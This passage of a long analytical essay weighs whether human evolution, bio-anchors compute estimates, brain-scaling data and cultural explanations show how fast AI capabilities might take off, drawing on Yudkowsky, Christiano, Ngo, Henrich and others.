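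Over the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, one bit per generation adds up to 30 kilobytes, and 600 bits per generation to 18 megabytes. The dispute is partly about what to count. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, criticise the common method of counting the DNA positions at which a change does harm. In their model, mutations appear one at a time and the population keeps those that help. The population eventually reaches the best possible genome if the positions do not affect one another, but if every position affects the value of every other, a genome of five million bases gets stuck after about 17 useful mutations. Any further single change would do harm, so the common method counts all five million positions and attributes ten million bits to selection, although nearly the whole sequence is as random as it was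 at the start. Real genes interact, so a search that takes one small step at a time can stop far from the best design, however long it runs.

All these limits apply to the information that selection can put into genes. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, also finds such a limit, but argues that evolved mechanisms of learning can overcome it. An animal that learns takes in information throughout its life, without waiting for selection to change genes over generations.

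### The cost in computation

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all living insects at about 10²⁴ and multiplied it by ten to cover other animals. They assumed a billion years of evolution. To simulate that in one year, a computer would have to carry out between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

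In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in a forecast that became known as the biological anchors report. She compared the computation needed to train a highly capable AI with several biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. The largest was the "evolution anchor", the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She put it at about 10⁴¹ operations by multiplying 10²⁵ operations per second by 10¹⁶ seconds. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives the figure as 10⁴⁵ and says that animals other than nematodes, which are tiny worms, contribute a negligible share of the total.

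Cotra's central forecast was that such an AI would arrive in the 2050s, which Alexander no longer considers plausible. He mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but it improved by about 200 per cent. She had relied on a study of image recognition, where the easy gains had already been made. Alexander does not blame the evolution anchor, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and the forecast barely changes if one uses only the human-brain anchor.

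In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on another criticism, from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had judged AI methods to be a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the state of AI in 2020. The total computation biology used should not be treated as the amount intelligence requires, because that amount depends on the method and methods have improved quickly.

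The last stretch of evolution, from the common ancestor with chimpanzees to humans, took far less computation than evolution as a whole. If between 10,000 and 100,000 individuals were alive at any time over about six million years (2 × 10¹⁴ seconds), and each brain performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is between 2 × 10³³ and 2 × 10³⁴ operations. If a generation lasts 25 years and each life counts as one trial, this stretch took between 2.4 and 24 billion trials.

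Training an AI model takes much less computation than evolution did. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by an engineer who is sceptical of very fast takeoff, estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Evolution from ape to human took at least 200 million times as many.

This sum leaves out most of what evolution had to do, mainly because it starts with the common ancestor, an ape with a brain that already let it see, remember, control its body and deal with other apes. That brain was the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. A loop without an equivalent starting point would have to develop one first. The sum also omits the environment that tested each animal, which a simulation would have to supply.

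Other omissions make the sum too high as an estimate of what the search required. Most of what a brain does in a lifetime contributes nothing to the search for better brains. Natural selection depended on little more from each life than the number of surviving offspring, and it had no mechanism for ending unpromising trials early to save computation.

The figure for the training run also leaves out earlier work. Researchers had already run many experiments to choose the model's design, and much of the training material was human writing, which contains what evolved brains had worked out over thousands of years. A single training run is closer to one person's learning than to the evolution of a species. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that training a network to match 32 years of human learning would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. The table gives the estimates in the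 same unit.

| Process | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution of nervous systems, repeated on a computer (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | about 10⁴¹ |
| Brains on the way from ape to human | 2 × 10³³ to 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Training equivalent of 32 years of human learning (*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*) | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Training of GPT-4 (*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*) | about 10²⁵ |

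The factor of 200 million shows that a system trained on the products of human intelligence can become very capable with far less computation than evolution used, but it does not measure how much better AI development is than natural selection as a search.

### Why blind variation is easy to beat

Gradient descent gets more information from each trial than selection does. No one could tell from an animal's number of surviving young which of its many genetic differences were responsible. When a neural network makes errors on some examples, gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each of its settings, which may number in the billions, would make the errors larger or smaller. It then adjusts all the settings together. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network on the same examples. Getting the same information by trial and error would require changing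 one setting at a time and rerunning the network after each change. But gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the settings, so it cannot directly choose between two very different kinds of network.

An improvement to a program can go into every copy at once, whereas a gene has to spread slowly through a population. Yudkowsky compares a gene to a Henry Ford who has to build one car, sell it, buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, and so on until he reaches a million. One species also cannot take over another's inventions, so foxes do not benefit from a better snake venom. In software, the variant that took 1,840 generations to spread would need one update, and developers would not lose 49 out of 50 good changes to accidents. They would still have to recognise a good change, however. Telling a system that solves 50.5 per cent of its tasks from one that solves 50 per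 cent takes about 80,000 attempts by each, so small gains are practical to find only where each test takes little time and compute.

Foresight lets a designer develop interdependent parts together instead of one after another. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred such parts in an afternoon, because they can plan each part to work with others that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky adds that people can learn from a single test, concentrate on the part that is causing trouble and decide which changes are worth trying. They can also make several changes at once, which can improve a design that any single change would make worse.

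Of these advantages, gradient descent and copying work without any understanding, so a loop far below human-level intelligence could have both. But foresight is a form of intelligence, and a weak AI would have less of it than the programmers in Yudkowsky's examples.

### Kruel's objection

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel (2011) objected that people who expect an intelligence explosion simply assume that directed search has a huge advantage over evolutionary discovery. He accepted that intelligence can pursue goals, think ahead, experiment directly, borrow solutions from others and reach a better design even when every intermediate design is worse. But he saw no evidence that these abilities are useful enough, given the resources they require, to sustain an explosion. He thought that intelligence depends on luck as much as evolution does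 to discover anything really new, and that a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require such a discovery. He also pointed out that aircraft still cannot match the energy efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds and insects.

The comparison with flight is weak. As one reader replied, physics makes small things stronger for their size than large ones, and an ant enlarged a thousand times would collapse under its own weight. Aircraft also fly faster and carry more than any animal. And the comparison is about the quality of the result, whereas the argument about outpacing evolution is about speed, and engineers took decades to develop those aircraft.

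The formulas for fixation supply some of the evidence that Kruel asked for. A gene has to spread through its carriers' descendants, which a computer file does not have to do. Kruel also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for both chess and Go. This is a mixed success for directed search, because AlphaZero learned in less calendar time than a human expert but, as *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out, played far more games of Go than any expert does in a lifetime. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes the changes for an evolutionary search, allow a more direct comparison with blind variation.

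Kruel's point about luck is harder to answer. Foresight is of little use if the next large gain depends on something nobody can anticipate. Faster trials and instant copying still help, because they allow more attempts and preserve every success, but that may not be enough if such discoveries become rarer as AI improves. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives a reason to expect this. Evolution arrived at similar solutions in many separate lineages, and human researchers have since repeated much of that search faster and found the same solutions. The essay concludes that a dramatically more efficient design is unlikely to exist close to the known ones. If that is right, an AI loop could repeat evolution's progress in a tiny fraction of the time and then slow down.

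## The step from ape to human as evidence that intelligence did not get harder to improve

Premise (3), that the last step to human intelligence was short, is the main evidence that gains in intelligence were not getting steeply harder to find. Selection had acted on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before the human and chimpanzee lines split, and it then produced human intelligence in about six million more.

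### What changed in six million years

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to 5.5–6.3 million years ago. Human brains now average about 1,330 millilitres, a little over three times the chimpanzee average of 405 (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023, *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*).

Brains of similar weight, such as a cow's and a chimpanzee's, can have very different numbers of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts brain cells by dissolving the tissue to free the nuclei, then staining them and counting samples under a microscope. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy but a primate brain only ten or eleven times as heavy. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as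 the primate scaling rule predicts for its size. The same rule predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee. A rodent brain as heavy as a human's would have about 12 billion. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with a remarkable number of neurons but no unusual way of packing them.

Elephants have even more neurons, about 257 billion. In MIRI's interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), Herculano-Houzel explains that 98 per cent of these are in the cerebellum, perhaps to control the trunk. The elephant's cerebral cortex is twice the size of a human one but has only a third as many neurons, so she suspects that the number of neurons in the cortex limits intelligence.

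The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from four men's brains, and that the only other study he could find, of five women's brains, found an average of 67 billion. He considers anything from 61 to 99 billion defensible. Across that range, humans would still have between 2 and 3.5 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee estimate.

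The parts of the human brain did not all grow in proportion, and the wiring changed too. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* compares the two species' long-range connections and finds the largest difference in the middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, where a bundle of fibres important for language extends further in humans. The prefrontal cortex, which many people regard as the seat of human intelligence, has no more than its expected share of neurons, according to a study that Neuroscience News reported in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). But the white matter that connects it takes up about 41 per cent more space than expected from other primates' brains, a figure that *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* cites from earlier work.

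Tens of millions of mutations separate humans from chimpanzees, and probably only a small fraction of them matter. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) found 1,596 regions where the human line changed unusually fast, with at least 29 changes in a stretch of 500 DNA letters. These regions make up 0.05 per cent of the genome, and some act as enhancers in the developing brain, raising the activity of genes. But the same method found 2,517 fast-changing regions in chimpanzees, so rapid genetic change does not by itself explain human intelligence. Much of the growth in brain size may have had a simple cause. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, changes in how a few regulating genes work keep human brains growing at the fast foetal rate into early infancy.

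Fossil skulls show that the steep rise in brain size began with the genus *Homo*, about 2.5 million years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* places the australopiths, early relatives of humans who walked upright, on the same line as apes when brain size is plotted against body size. The table combines average brain volumes from Tattersall and colleagues with neuron numbers from Herculano-Houzel, who estimated the numbers for extinct species from skull size.

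| Species | Average brain volume | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 ml | 28 billion (predicted) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | 27 to 35 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 ml | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml | 76 to 90 billion |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 76 to 90 billion |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 ml | no separate estimate |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 ml | 86 billion (counted) |

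Researchers disagree about how steady the rise was. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 plausible versions of the data because the fossils' dates, body weights and family relationships are uncertain. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, after allowing for body size, and that they grew faster in later species. Tattersall and colleagues call the growth extremely irregular and think that researchers sort the fossils into too few species. They point out that *Homo naledi* still had a brain of about 500 millilitres some 300,000 years ago, but they also find that brains grew in at least three separate lines of *Homo*. Neither account shows growth slowing as brains approached their modern size.

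### Why a costly organ kept growing

Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. The human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, therefore needs some 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of what the body uses. Yudkowsky puts the share at 20 per cent and argues in his 2013 report that an organ using this much energy would not have kept growing unless additional thinking kept providing an advantage.

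An animal can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else that helps it leave offspring. If a little more energy would do more good in the immune system than in the brain, selection favours animals that shift some there, until extra energy would help about equally in either. Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. The effect on brain size depends on how much the animal would benefit from more thinking. If it already outwits the deer it hunts and would gain nothing from being cleverer, selection favours a smaller brain that does the same work.

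If more thinking is still valuable, however, a more efficient brain is worth enlarging. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When light gets cheaper, for example, people can use so much more of it that their bills go up. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that larger brains still produced more thinking, and that more thinking still produced more offspring.

Brain size increased only about fourfold, not a hundredfold, from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence against the view of some sceptics that each equal step in intelligence needs many times more computing power than the one before. He thinks most of the gain came from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information in the same amount of tissue. Organ size can evolve quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would have appeared much sooner.

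Herculano-Houzel's account of diet weakens both inferences. She calculates that about 60 billion additional neurons required another 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes probably could not get from their food, and she proposes that cooking supplied the energy. If so, larger brains might have been useful all along but needed more energy than raw food provided, and the long delay does not show that better algorithms had to come first. The extra energy could also have allowed the brain to grow even as each added neuron brought less benefit. But the energy supply does not fully explain the growth, because the extra energy could have gone into larger bodies or more offspring, and an unusually large share went to the brain.

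### The smallest gain that selection can use

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that returns can't fall very far before evolution more or less stops, because a mutation with a smaller advantage is less likely to spread to fixation. If useful brain mutations gave only a tenth of their former advantage, only a tenth as many would spread and each would add a tenth as much, so fitness would rise a hundred times more slowly.

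Yudkowsky sees no such slowdown in the fossils. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that named fossils are arbitrary markers, but he reads brain sizes, the shape of the throat, and the remains of tools and campfires as signs of steady or slightly accelerating progress.

One possible reason for this steadiness is that selection on brains became stronger. Brains are more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions, which may depend on armour. If selection on brains had been a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years could have involved as much selection for better brains as all the time since the first multicellular animals. Yudkowsky concedes that this selection almost certainly did become stronger, perhaps by a lot, and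 that the increase could account for the whole apparent acceleration, in which case improvements may not have become any easier to find.

He denies that this makes steeply diminishing returns plausible, because every mutation that spread still had to give a worthwhile advantage. If there was a lot of selection, those advantages should add up to a very large difference between human and chimpanzee minds. In his view, nobody can consistently believe in a small difference, a lot of selection and sharply falling returns per mutation all at once.

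But the minimum applies to fitness, not intelligence. When selection on intelligence is stronger, the same gain in intelligence brings more offspring. If selection became ten times stronger, a typical mutation could have added only a tenth as much to intelligence and still had the same chance of spreading. So Yudkowsky's concession allows for the decline he wants to rule out, and nobody knows how large that decline could have been.

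Yudkowsky discusses one version of this problem, in which everyone wants the cleverest available mate and someone barely cleverer than their rivals may have many more children. An AI working on a scientific problem gains no comparable advantage from being slightly better. He accepts that human evolution is weaker evidence about AI to the extent that our ancestors chose mates this way. He still thinks that finding diminishing returns in the evidence takes a "baroque interpretation" of it.

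The argument also covers only the mutations that spread, so it doesn't limit how long a population waits for the next useful one. If useful mutations became rarer, progress could slow even if each one was as valuable as before. The faster brain growth in later species is evidence against a long slowdown of this kind, but stronger selection could have hidden a mild one.

### One species far ahead

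Humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, which Yudkowsky would not expect if its returns diminished steeply. He would expect intelligence to look more like poison, which many species have, though none has driven out the rest by having a far better one. Full grammar, for example, should then have taken much longer to evolve than protolanguage, a simpler form of speech without complex grammar. Chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while our ancestors were evolving grammar.

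This argument assumes that chimpanzees were under about as much pressure to become more intelligent as our ancestors were. If selection on brains was much stronger in the human line, as Yudkowsky thinks likely, chimpanzees would have fallen behind even if returns were diminishing. Culture may also explain much of the difference between the two species.

Humans also had close competitors until recently. According to Tattersall and colleagues, several human-like species usually coexisted before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, died out only about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and other apes looks so wide today partly because the species in between are extinct.

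The evidence comes from a single branch of the evolutionary tree. Brain growth in three lines of *Homo* is only partly independent evidence, because those lines inherited much the same bodies and way of life from a common ancestor. Some of their relatives did not follow this pattern. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, had a brain of around 430 millilitres and still made sophisticated tools. There is also an observation selection effect, because only a species whose ancestors kept getting more intelligent could ask how hard it had been.

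### What it means that brains stopped growing

Brain growth eventually stopped, and average brain volume in *Homo sapiens* has fallen by 11 per cent since the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. In 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that there had been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution, partly because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. The birth canal may limit brain size, but he was not sure that humans are close to that limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. In a footnote, he considered it plausible that recent gains in efficiency have reduced the resources that brains need rather than made brains larger. That would mean either that more thinking no longer led to many more offspring, or that more brain tissue no longer produced much more thinking.

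By the reasoning about light bulbs, a brain that becomes more efficient and then shrinks is a sign of diminishing returns. This is a problem for premise (3) because it appears at the human end of the record, the part most relevant to an AI approaching human ability.

How much diminishing returns weaken this argument depends on whether intelligence became harder to increase or only led to fewer additional offspring. Many people considered the mathematician John von Neumann the most intelligent person of his time, yet his brain was not visibly much larger than average, and he had one child. His case suggests that much more intelligence was possible without a larger brain, and that it did not necessarily lead to more offspring. If only the return in offspring fell, AI developers have no reason to expect the same slowdown, since they can select directly for ability.

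Brain size may also be a poor measure of how intelligence changed. Among people today, it correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and some of that may come from childhood nutrition. No living ape makes stone tools in the wild. Some australopiths did so before about 2.8 million years ago, but Tattersall and colleagues find no accompanying growth in australopith brains. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that neuron numbers determine cognitive performance is ambiguous even in primates, the best-studied group. A smooth curve of brain volumes could therefore hide sudden jumps in intelligence, or long periods without progress.

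### The threshold version

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same biology for a different argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The human brain is three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently, and these differences evolved in small steps. Yet only humans have been to the Moon, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this contrast as evidence of at least one threshold effect.

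The step from ape to human has been compared to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and keeps growing if it leads to slightly more than one. Adding uranium gradually raises the average past one without changing how individual neutrons behave.

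In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated that his reactor in Chicago would pass this point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team put neutron-absorbing rods in place before adding the 57th layer, then pulled one out a little at a time. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because nobody knows what took our ancestors past their threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. An AI might need only one more ability to pass the threshold, such as long-term memory, or it might need a new design and a decade of research. They conclude that people should not wait to act until AI matches humans at every mental task, since there might be very little time left by then.

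One weakness of the argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, is that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so they may have no equivalent of the threshold that changed everything for our ancestors. Another is that the threshold is unlikely to be a matter of size alone. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and gives an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, an increase of about a thousandfold in four years. That is about five fourfold increases in a row, each at least as large in proportion as the increase from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a great deal, but not by five times the difference between chimpanzees and people.

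The threshold version also fits poorly with the argument from steady returns. If crossing one threshold produced most of the human lead, that lead is evidence of a single large gain, but it is little evidence of how much earlier or later improvements would be worth.

### Difficulty for evolution and difficulty for engineers

Improvements that were easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky imagines two curves, one for evolution and one for engineers, that show how much effort each further gain in intelligence takes. He expects the engineers' curve to be lower throughout because people, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. But the curves could still have different shapes, so further gains could get harder for engineers at a point where they did not for evolution.

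Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to get to *Homo sapiens*. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years for the first part and less than two million for the second. He accepts that it is possible, since the first part might be vastly easier for engineers than for evolution and the second only slightly easier. But no observation suggests that the relative difficulty differs in this way. Humans and chimpanzees have most of their brain structures in common, and he compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake. Engineers who could build the intelligence that chimpanzees already have should be able to add what humans have beyond it.

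The comparison works only if engineers build the same kind of mind that evolution did. Yudkowsky says that if he learned the last part really had taken as long as the first, he would suppose that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one. AI development has in fact taken a different route from evolution. Language models could write essays while they still lacked the lasting memory that any ape has. The problems left to solve in an AI "just below human level" may therefore be quite different from those that remained for *Homo erectus*.

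If premise (3) is right and the two curves have roughly similar shapes, developers should not expect the work to become steeply harder just before AI reaches human level, which would remove one reason to expect a long delay there. Fossils can't show how hard progress is beyond human level, so for that range Yudkowsky relies on evidence that human minds are far from the best possible design, such as the fact that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

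Even if intelligence did not get any harder to improve as it increased, that would not show that a closed loop can start below human level. A system too weak to find any improvements would stay where it is, however easy the next one might be for a more capable system.

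## Culture, inheritance and selection targets as other explanations of the human lead

Using the step from ape to human as evidence about intelligence assumes that humans are ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they have better brains. Other explanations attribute most of the lead to accumulated knowledge, a change in what natural selection rewarded, or the removal of a bottleneck that had held back every earlier species. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI, which may never face the conditions behind the human jump or may already be past them.

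### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

The best-known direct comparison of apes and children is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, by Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007). They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others involved dealing with another individual, such as following a person's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

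On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees were right about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children scored about 74 per cent and the apes 33 to 36 per cent. If humans simply had more general intelligence from an early age, the children should have done better than the apes on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans develop special skills for learning from others early in life, and that these skills then let them learn the rest of what their group knows.

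Several primatologists, including Frans de Waal and Christophe Boesch, objected that the conditions favoured the children. The experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by their own species, often with a parent beside them. Russell and colleagues reported in 2011 that apes raised in close contact with people did better on the social tests than other captive apes, though no better on the physical ones. Part of the social gap may therefore come from experience rather than inherited ability.

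The difference in age is a more serious limitation. The children were two and a half, with many years of brain development ahead of them, and many of the apes were much older. Their equal scores on the physical tests do not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees would be equal without culture.

### How know-how and genes reinforce each other

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich develops the cultural explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), arguing that people survive on know-how that no individual could work out in a lifetime. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who were stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that local people lived on, but didn't follow the full local method of preparing it, and they wasted away despite having plenty to eat. The local people had no such trouble, though their brains were no better than the explorers'.

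In Henrich's account, know-how also changes genes. Once a group cooks its food, its members can manage with smaller teeth and shorter guts, which leaves more energy for the brain. A larger brain can learn more from other people, and there is more to learn as the group's knowledge grows. Selection therefore favours good learners more strongly, and their descendants add to what the group knows. If this is right, culture caused some of the growth in brain size that premise (3) treats as a record of selection finding better brains.

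Henrich uses two imaginary populations to show why contact between people matters. Each "Genius" has a 10 per cent chance of making an invention unaided and has one friend to learn from. Each "Butterfly" is a hundred times less likely to make it, at 0.1 per cent, but has ten friends. A person has a 50 per cent chance of learning the invention from each friend who has it. The share of Geniuses who end up with the invention, *x*, satisfies *x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*x*, which gives about 18 per cent. Among the Butterflies, the share is 99.9 per cent.

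An invention, like a nuclear chain reaction, keeps spreading only if each person who has it passes it on to more than one other on average. A Genius passes it on to half a person on average, so it soon dies out unless someone invents it again. The first Butterfly to have it passes it on to about five others. A population could therefore cross the threshold because its members met more often or copied one another more accurately, without getting any better at inventing.

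### The late arrival of human power

The timing also favours the cultural explanation. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) argues that the most important differences between humans and chimpanzees are symbolic language and technology that each generation improves, and that both developed gradually, long after the two lineages separated. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody to teach them. Chimpanzees also outperform people on some tests of working memory.

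Vinding calls these differences "zero-to-one" steps that cannot happen again. A future AI could make physics more accurate, but it could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some. He concludes that one AI system is unlikely to suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, because human power came from exchanges among many brains rather than a change inside one.

The timing is good evidence that better brains were not enough, but weaker evidence about how large later gains can be. People already had physics, books and cumulative technology in 1700, so Vinding would have to classify everything since then as a refinement, including electricity, antibiotics and computers. An AI that caused that much change in a few years would have started a very fast takeoff without taking any zero-to-one step.

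He also disputes the idea that human ability spans only a small range. Elo ratings in chess measure how likely one player is to beat another. A novice has a rating of about 800, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates for the best possible player are around 3,600, so the range of human ability in chess is much wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play. Computers took more than four decades to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. But perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, which limits how far ahead anyone can get, and scientific research has no such obvious limit.

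Culture cannot be the whole explanation either, because chimpanzees raised among people still do not learn algebra. Some difference in the brain allows humans to absorb what others know. That difference may have been small and still had enormous effects, because it gave each person access to the discoveries of thousands of others.

The cultural account suggests that AI can have much of the human advantage from the start, because developers can train it on what people have written. This would explain why language models could write essays so early. An AI slightly better than people at adding to knowledge would then just be adding to a very large existing stock, not starting a separate civilisation. That would change if many copies of the AI built up knowledge among themselves faster than people could. How capable the AI would have to be depends partly on whether such accumulation counts as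 self-improvement.

### A change in what selection rewarded

Culture alone does not explain why other apes never developed the skills it requires. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an answer in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that a chimpanzee's survival and reproduction depend very little on designing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge, so selection hardly acted on those abilities. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at them. Once these abilities became more useful, they could improve very quickly.

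Natural selection has no foresight, so it could not favour a skill for what distant descendants would do with it. It also acts mainly on individuals, so it did little to favour sharing knowledge, which can be immensely valuable to a group while bringing little gain to the person who shares it.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. Christiano expects them to find simple changes that greatly increase usefulness while the systems are otherwise still weak. An AI at the stage corresponding to a chimpanzee would then already do valuable work, and usefulness would rise continuously rather than jump near human level.

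In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo says this argument requires two claims to be true. He gives a rough probability of 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30 per cent to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. He does not combine the two estimates.

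Ngo considers three reasons why no other animal has advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimates how likely each is to be the most important:

- Such skills may not be very useful to an animal with weaker general and social abilities (40 per cent).
- They may be useful, but selection may not have favoured them directly (45 per cent).
- They may be too complex for such an animal to evolve (15 per cent).

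Only the claim that selection did not directly favour these skills fits Christiano's argument well. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and listeners risk being deceived, so its early stages might have brought an individual little benefit. Yet many animals evolved forms of altruism despite similar obstacles, often by helping relatives first.

The other two reasons suggest that AI could also improve abruptly. Work by Lewis and Laland, which Ngo cites, shows how the usefulness of culture can rise steeply. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95 per cent it survives for about twenty, so a modest gain in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. Similarly, an AI might get little out of some ability until its other abilities were good enough, even if developers had been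 trying to make that ability useful all along.

Ngo also doubts that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple ones. Training also determines most of the detailed design of a modern network, and developers do not fully understand the result. They may train on whatever is easiest to measure and miss the ability they need. A late discovery could then have a larger effect than an early one, because developers would have more computing power to exploit it.

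In support of his view, Christiano notes in a footnote to his essay that people can do the parts of a job that an AI cannot, so an AI with serious gaps can still be valuable. An animal has nobody to make up for its weaknesses, so it must do everything well enough to survive.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* and then debated it with him. In the transcript, they agree that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability but disagree about what follows from this. Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear power plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which our ancestors practised, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of all three. In his view, this shows that a small addition to an ape's brain can produce abilities across a very wide range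 of subjects, whether or not evolution selected for them.

Yudkowsky also accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by giving reasons why the human case might not apply to AI and then assuming smooth progress by default. Yudkowsky wants a positive reason to expect a smooth curve. He concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different if developers aim for generality, and he finds it very plausible that AI will first become general while it is still weaker than a human.

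Given that concession, the two disagree less than their tone suggests. The human case shows that a brain not very different from an ape's can have very broad abilities, but it doesn't show how different such a design is from a language model, or whether developers would reach useful but narrower systems first.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how a feedback loop would begin. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the interval could be very short, as it is when a nuclear reaction passes its threshold. Christiano compares the transition to cultural evolution, which overtook genetic evolution when it became equally fast, rather than when it was already infinitely faster. He expects AI to overtake human researchers in the same way. It might double the speed of AI research in a year, double it again in six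 months and again in three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to two years, so even the gradual view allows for a very fast takeoff.

In the November 2021 continuation of the discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky try to settle their differences with an analogy about cheetahs. Yudkowsky supposes that general intelligence is a substance, "G", that brains produce, and that a small amount of it does not make an animal fast. Someone who invested only in speed would have spent money on muscles and tendons for millions of years and ignored humans until they built cars, when they already dominated the planet. He thinks investors could overlook the most important branch of AI in the same way, because its early products would be worse than specialised machines.

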